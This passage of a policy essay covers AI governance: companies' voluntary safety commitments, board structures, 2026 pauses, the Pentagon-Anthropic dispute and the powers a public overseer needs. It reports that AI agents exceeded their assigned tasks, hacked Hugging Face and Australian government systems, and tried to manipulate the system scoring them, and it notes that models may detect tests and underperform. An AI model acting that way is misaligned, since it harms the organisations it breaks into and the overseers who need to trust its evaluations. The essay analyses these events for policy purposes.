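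Secrecy is an even weaker excuse on some other points. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but such rewards have to be publicised to attract many reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other actions undermined those steps, and companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-made audio and images. The study can't show that the promises changed anything either, because a company might have done the same work without them. The main lesson is that commitments like these should be designed with a way to monitor them. The White House created none, so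 more than a year after most companies had signed, careful researchers with hundreds of documents still couldn't tell which companies had kept their commitments.

Later assessments used different criteria, so they can't show a trend, but the results weren't much better. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a halt to the AI race. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average of about 40 out of 100 that month. The average was 58 in 2024, but on a different set of questions.

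### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company that governs itself can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

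Anthropic publicly explained why it replaced the pledge. Its main reason was the argument from necessity that it also uses to justify building frontier models at all. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't have helped anyone by halting model training. The company also said that some safeguards it had once expected to need were very hard for one firm to achieve alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. In place of the pledge, it offered published safety plans and regular risk reports.

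The reasoning is plausible, but a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would apply even when pausing put the company at a disadvantage. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much, even if it never promised to. The new policy protects the public least when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Other companies also reserved the right to loosen their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has a clause like this, one reckless company can free all the others from their promises.

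Companies have failed to keep some of their commitments. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about safety. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter of complaint. Google said it had honoured its commitments, and nothing further happened.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

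OpenAI and Anthropic both built unusual structures to give someone other than investors the final say. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission but not to shareholders. That structure was tested on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

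OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it couldn't keep him out because the company's value lay in employees who could leave. Those employees were also about to be able to sell their shares at a high price. This weakens the hope that a company's own staff will hold it to its mission. But the case isn't a clean test of safety governance, because the directors explained their decision badly and a law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety.

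OpenAI then wanted a structure that investors would find easier to accept. It dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control after critics, former employees and the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected. Under the arrangement it completed in October 2025, the nonprofit owns about a quarter of a public benefit corporation and appoints its directors. As a condition of not opposing the change, the attorneys general obtained commitments, including one that a safety committee of the nonprofit keeps the authority to halt a release. These commitments are the most dependable part of OpenAI's self-governance because the attorneys general can go to court over them.

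Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that entitles them, in stages, to elect a majority of the board. In principle, this makes the trust stronger than an advisory panel, because trustees who think the company is being reckless can replace the people in charge. But a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also choose their own successors, so they make Anthropic's executives answerable to disinterested people, but not to the public. They are not yet known to have defied the company over a profitable model, and Anthropic's new public shareholders will make doing so harder.

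### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked Hugging Face and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The damage was small, but Hugging Face raised the alarm before OpenAI did, having detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible.

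Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's model broke into another company's systems in August, and Google admitted to an incident in September. Several of these break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, so the companies' own safety work caused the harm. All four companies had voluntary policies on such risks.

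Then companies started to hold things back.

| When | What the company held back | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error |
| Late September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers raised safety concerns |
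| November | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run to January | No incident of its own, according to Amodei |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports the August pause, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the November one. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, so that AI systems don't improve their successors faster than people can check them. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

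These decisions count in favour of self-governance because no law made either company stop, and stopping was expensive. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and argued that six weeks is a substantial time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic delayed even though rivals were close behind, which was more than its February policy appeared to require. At OpenAI, an internal check worked as intended when the company gave up a flagship release because its researchers objected.

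Companies, then, do sometimes act before harm occurs. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, and the September incident was closer to a near miss. But every pause in the table came after the Hugging Face break-in, when the press, investigators and politicians were watching. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the November delay may be true of that week at Anthropic, but it came four months after the company had admitted to three break-ins. A harder test would be a long, costly pause while the public was paying no attention and competitors carried on, and no such pause happened in 2026.

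The number of pauses also doesn't show how often a company's internal checks fail, because the public hears about the times a company stopped but not the times someone inside asked for a pause and was refused. When a company does pause, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixed the problem before going on. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, after blocking internet access and having its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The test was sensible, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided that the results were good enough.

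The strongest testimony against relying on self-governance comes from the companies practising it. On the day of the November announcement, Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's leadership also pressed for tighter rules that day, and both companies cited their own pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

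Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable", and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may mean it, but he would have to reach that conclusion while running a company that the stock market valued at about $1.3 trillion, and an outsider who had reached it sooner could do nothing about it.

### A one-page accord

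The US government responded to the incidents with more self-governance. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

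Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
3. An outside auditor independently assesses both.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

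The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments because it covers a few developers instead of a mixed group and brings in an outsider. Officials met the companies on 3 December and added deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the January deadline.

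The accord lacks two safeguards that the nuclear industry has. INPO's inspectors came from an institute shared by all the operators, so no plant could choose a more lenient inspector. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want the contract renewed. The nuclear industry also had a regulator with the power to intervene, and when INPO's pressure failed at Peach Bottom, the NRC could close the plant. An auditor under the accord who finds something alarming reports to the company's own board. If the board does nothing, the accord provides no formal way to enforce the company's promise, which the president called "morally binding" in September. The FTC and the states could still act under other laws if they learned of the problem.

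## When a company and an elected government disagree, whose decision should stand?

Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after it lost a court case against the same administration. They had been fighting since February over whether a company that sells AI to the military may limit how the military uses it. Many people who distrust corporate power sided with the unelected company against the elected government.

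### How the Pentagon dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

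Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for many purposes, including offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

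On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential.

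Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

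Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which his under secretary, Emil Michael, called Anthropic a hostile party. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
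|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law at issue | A supply-chain provision for military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
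| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked but had broken the law by making an example of a critic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that her permanent injunction still applies to that designation.

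The Washington judges didn't dispute her reading of the narrower law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could train in a refusal that the military didn't want. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had listed "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and hadn't meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms.

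Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), and the exclusion stands in the meantime.

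Both courts ruled on what Hegseth could lawfully do to a supplier that disagreed with him, not on who should set the limits for military AI. For now, he may keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but he may not order those contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

### The argument for the government

There is a serious argument behind Hegseth's remark about unelected executives:

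1. In a democracy, the public should control what its armed forces do.
2. It does so through an elected president, who commands them, and an elected Congress, which makes their laws and pays for them.
3. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses of its product takes away part of that control.
4. Nobody elected the supplier, and voters can't remove it.
5. So the supplier should allow every lawful use.

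The fourth premise is true, and few people would reject the first. There is more evidence for the third than Anthropic's supporters tend to admit. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a general who has to phone the company for permission during an attack has lost some control over the operation, and so have the voters he works for.

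In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He said he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. His reason resembles Amodei's, and an elected government at war had to plan around his refusal. Anyone who thinks Amodei was entitled to refuse should be ready to say the same of Musk.

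### Lawful according to whom?

The second premise conflates the executive branch with Congress. The demand for all lawful uses came from the Department of Defense, and Hegseth, whom the president appointed, later extended it to every AI contract. Congress never voted on it. A president's election entitles him to command the military under the laws Congress has made. His administration therefore has a much better claim than Anthropic to decide how the military fights, but it can't claim that Congress has settled the matter.

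When Hegseth stretched the supply-chain law to cover Anthropic, he was arguably overriding elected legislators as well as a company. Congress passed the older version of the law after a foreign intelligence service got into Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Just Security warned that members of Congress should not take it lightly when an official uses such a power to win a dispute over contract terms.

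"Lawful" can also just mean that nobody has passed a law against something yet. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies, including the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. This mattered less when analysts had to read the data themselves, but an AI model could combine everyone's movements, purchases and posts into millions of individual files. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to ban agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never voted on the bill. It is therefore hard to say that the people's representatives have either approved or rejected this kind of surveillance.

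Autonomous weapons are a similar case. The main American rule on them is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A defense secretary can rewrite it, so "all lawful uses" would partly depend on what Hegseth later chose to permit.

None of this gives Anthropic the right to fill the gaps. Abiri argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and that the answer shouldn't depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. But Anthropic's refusal left Congress free to permit or ban both uses, and the Pentagon free to buy a rival's model.

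### Declining a sale

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a supplier that won't allow every lawful use can also decline to sell. A printer who refuses to print a party's leaflets hasn't taken control of the election. Even Thayer (2026), who defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a "mission-critical" vendor that keeps supplying the government while reserving control over lawful military uses.

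This objection is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have resolved it simply by ending the contract and buying from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help it do. Hegseth instead tried to stop Anthropic from doing business with thousands of other companies. The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to choose its tools, but not punishing a company for saying no.

The appeals court reasoned that the military needs to keep a risky product out of its contractors' work as well as its own. That is a fair concern, but the judges' reasons would apply to almost any AI developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. Every frontier developer also trains its models to refuse some requests. The court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers'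 questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties. They similarly argued that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

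The right to decline gets weaker as a supplier becomes harder to replace. According to Abiri, who draws on several news reports, Central Command was still using Claude to help identify targets when the United States attacked Iran. Trump had already banned it, Abiri reports, but it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. If the military can't manage without a product, the supplier's refusal is close to the veto that Hegseth described. The government can guard against this by keeping more than one supplier and settling the terms before it depends on any of them. A supplier that wants the right to walk away should give enough notice that nobody dies because it left.

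### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that none of his other vendors had raised the same concerns. In February Axios reported that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's ban and said the deal respected much the same limits Anthropic had wanted.

The two companies wrote these limits differently. OpenAI's published terms allowed all lawful purposes and tied its limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He had just lost the contract to a competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. He later apologised for the memo's tone.

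One democratic advantage of OpenAI's approach is that the limit changes when Congress changes the law, so the company doesn't set itself above the legislature. But a limit tied to Pentagon policy also changes when the secretary changes the policy, and he was the person the limit was supposed to restrain. Anthropic's version would have stayed in place after a policy change, but it would also have left a private company's judgment in place even if Congress had later disagreed with it.

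OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon shouldn't designate its rival Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities.

### June 2026: the government says stop

In June 2026 the government was the more cautious side. Citing national security, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. The controls therefore covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, which led the company to cut off access for everyone.

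The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model too. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that the administration lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

Whose decision should stand should depend on whether the government is forbidding something or forcing someone to help, rather than on which side is more careful. Anthropic was the more careful side in February and the government was in June, but being careful doesn't give anyone the right to decide. In June the government stopped a company from exposing other people to a risk, which is an ordinary job for a government. In February it tried to make a company take part in something the company objected to. Democracies can do that too, but they usually pass a law first, as they do for a military draft, and often make exceptions for conscience.

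The Defense Production Act is a law of roughly this kind. Congress passed it in 1950 so that presidents could make industry put defence orders first. It is unsettled whether the Act would let a president strip the limits from an AI model. If Hegseth had carried out that threat, a court could have decided the central question of whether Congress has authorized the government to compel a developer's help.

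### Regulation by phone call

The June suspension had a better purpose than the February ultimatum, but the method was still poor. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and, in Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, criticise it as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

An agency that makes an ordinary rule has to publish a draft, take public comments, and give reasons that a court can review. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements when it rewrote the export law in 2018, largely because foreign policy often needs speed and secrecy. The exemption makes sense for missile parts, but less sense when the government is deciding whether millions of people may use a piece of software.

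Private negotiation adds problems of its own. A company that gets its product back by bargaining may have promised something in return, and the public may never learn what. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time, so the company had an extra reason to be agreeable. Nothing suggests that the suspension was retaliation, and the pressure on OpenAI counts against that idea. But a president who can suspend a product and restore it in private could use that power against a critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. (Safeguards against an overseer who abuses its power are a separate matter.)

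The administration can argue in its defence that only the executive could have acted in time. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and a public rule takes months at best. The National Law Review described officials in May considering whether to require government clearance before frontier models were released, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about hacking. The officials had only voluntary testing agreements. If they believed a model on sale was dangerous, they could already use export controls.

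Developers make the same argument from necessity. A president, unlike a developer, has won an election, but he has the same duty to hand the decision over. The restriction was short, but to meet that duty the administration would also have had to publish its reasons and the terms on which it lifted the restriction, and then ask Congress for a proper procedure. The White House framework from March had advised Congress not to create an AI regulator, so the administration can't keep citing the lack of one.

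### People without a vote

Both disputes were between Americans, but they affected many non-Americans. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and collect some of it. Iranians near a target had no vote on the war, the contract or Claude's training. In June, foreign users lost access to a product because of a decision by a US government department.

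Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains what seems wrong when a factory pollutes a river just upstream of a border. It also fits frontier AI well, since a pandemic started with a model's help would kill people everywhere. But the principle is difficult to apply.

Who a decision affects depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. If Congress bans an AI model, the ban affects people who would have used it, whereas permitting the model affects the people it harms. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that the consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything.

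Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, OpenAI is greatly affected when Anthropic releases a model, but that is no reason to give OpenAI a vote on the release. Few Americans would give Russia a say in US defence policy, although that policy affects Russians.

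Some theorists therefore give a say only to people who are subject to a decision, meaning those who have to obey it. This rule is much easier to apply because it roughly matches citizenship and residence. But it leaves out the Kenyan who catches the engineered virus, because she didn't have to obey the decision.

A modest version of the all-affected principle seems the most defensible for AI. People who face a serious risk from a decision should have someone who can speak for them before it is made and demand an explanation afterwards. A government could provide this without a world election by notifying other governments before a dangerous model is released, hearing their objections, and accepting liability for harm outside its borders. Elected governments and AI companies all fall well short of this.

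### What international bodies can supply

Countries without frontier developers have little say in the existing rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate, which Chesterman worked on, that only the seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives. About a hundred countries had joined none.

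International bodies can gather evidence that no single government controls, as the UN's climate panel does, and give small countries a place to question large ones. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In Bovens's terms, these could supply information and debate, but not consequences.

International bodies can also carry out inspections if governments let them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites because countries signed treaties that allow it to. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving. An AI inspectorate would depend above all on the United States and China, which have the most secrets to protect from each other.

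An international body can't provide a mandate from the world's people, because its members are governments, many of which were never freely elected. Tuvalu's vote in the UN General Assembly also counts as much as India's, which may be fair to the countries but gives each person in India far less representation than each person in Tuvalu.

Chesterman objects to the "we" that writers on global governance often use when they say what should happen. States control markets, chips and the companies themselves, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. Neither the states nor the companies have much reason to give up power to a common body. He thinks it usually takes a crisis to create a major international institution, as the Second World War led to the United Nations. He cites the treaty that protected the ozone layer as an example of governments moving quickly without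 a crisis.

In the meantime, countries can still set conditions for selling models at home, as Italy did with ChatGPT. If Kenya and other countries did this together, their combined market could be too large for a developer to ignore. That would give Kenyans some say over the models they use, but none over a model that someone abroad uses to make a virus.

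## What must a democratic overseer be able to know, decide and enforce?

Italy's data protection authority could make OpenAI change ChatGPT in 2023 because it already had the legal power to do so. A public body supervising frontier developers would need broader powers. Most of these powers follow from accountability, which involves a forum that can get information, question the developer and impose consequences.

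The overseer needs a right to information about a model and the ability to understand it without the developer's help. Its powers must include stopping a release, because no later penalty can undo a catastrophe, and it must be able to use them quickly enough to make a difference. Because a public body with these powers makes decisions for other people, it owes them reasons and a chance to object, and it must itself be accountable to someone.

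### Information, including about unreleased models

Before a developer releases a model to the public, it should have to tell the overseer what the model can do, how staff tested it and what went wrong. The duty should also cover models that the company uses only internally, because these can do damage without being released.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had earlier failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, and it was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

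| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by now | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
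| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

A duty to report promptly would have shortened the 29 days from 12 August to 10 September, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the government didn't. It wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI found the breach only by going back over billions of test and training runs. So developers also need a duty to monitor their models as they run. The government was to blame for the last part of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

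A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

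Kwon's admission about discovery matters most because the government depended on the company to learn that it had been hacked. Disclosing such incidents was entirely up to the companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. It seems feasible, since OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours once it had begun monitoring training in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

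An overseer needs the right to inspect logs, interview staff and choose what to investigate, because it can't rely on companies' reports alone. When OpenAI brought in outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Companies may report less if every report can lead to a fine. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the Australian committee's final report therefore recommends that regulators be barred from basing penalties on certain information that companies have to hand over. Regulators could still investigate independently. American aviation has a similar rule, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty. This protection is reasonable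 as long as the overseer can gather evidence itself. Otherwise, a company could escape punishment because it was the only source of evidence.

### Power to delay, restrict or stop

In 1960 a drug company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. A new drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the evidence incomplete, and each time the company had to start again. She still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The next year Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

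An overseer of frontier systems needs Kelsey's power to refuse. It should also be able to attach conditions, such as restricting a model to vetted users, and to order a company to stop using a model internally. Without these powers, it can only issue warnings or fines. A developer that expects to earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early would still expect to profit after paying a $100 million fine. The power to block a release matters even more when anyone could download the model afterward.

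It also matters what happens when the overseer hasn't made a decision. If a model can be released unless the overseer objects, an understaffed overseer will let dangerous models through because it runs out of time. If every model has to wait for approval, it will hold up harmless ones, and such delays also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that arrived two years late. A sensible compromise would require approval only for models that cross a set threshold of danger, and let developers release the rest after notifying the overseer.

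### Expertise and money that companies don't control

Kelsey was a doctor and a pharmacologist, so she didn't need the company to interpret its studies for her. By contrast, the regulator that certified Boeing's 737 MAX had delegated much of the work to Boeing's employees and didn't fully understand a new system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

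Rost argues that all oversight depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate a system independently. He contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the courts forced disclosure. An agency given a frontier model's files would still need people able to study them and computers able to run them.

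Australia also left its experts out at first. Nine days after OpenAI's email, Services Australia hadn't contacted the country's AI Safety Institute. A minister's representative then suggested briefing the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised". When the government announced plans for an AI regulator in November, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan provided for people who could test models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

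An overseer's independent funding can come from industry fees instead of taxes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees that nuclear operators must pay by law, so a company can't withhold its fee when it dislikes an inspection. The overseer also has to pay well enough to keep its specialists, and it has to restrict how soon they can go to work for a developer. Otherwise it risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

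Governments have financial interests too. The American agency that supervised offshore drilling also collected the government's oil revenue, and the government split the agency up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Australia's government wants AI companies to invest in the country, and OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney. Such interests are a good reason to keep the officials who judge a model's safety separate from those who seek investment from its developer.

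### Speed without a vote on every model

A legislature could not debate each new model in time, but it can set the purpose and limits of the rules in law and let an agency write and update the technical details. It can also agree on triggers in advance. For example, the law could automatically put a model's release on hold if the model does well enough on a test of its ability to help make weapons.

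The FDA already does something similar for medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying for each one. This would suit routine updates to an AI model, but not an update that gives it a dangerous new ability.

Triggers can also fail. A model may detect that it is being tested and underperform, or a developer may design its training to stay just under the threshold. The overseer therefore needs discretion to act below the threshold, and the law should set dates for reviewing it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the Australian committee wanted an ongoing parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new regulation when required. Without such arrangements,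 an overseer will act too late or improvise, as the US government improvised with export controls in June 2026.

### Reasons, and a way to object

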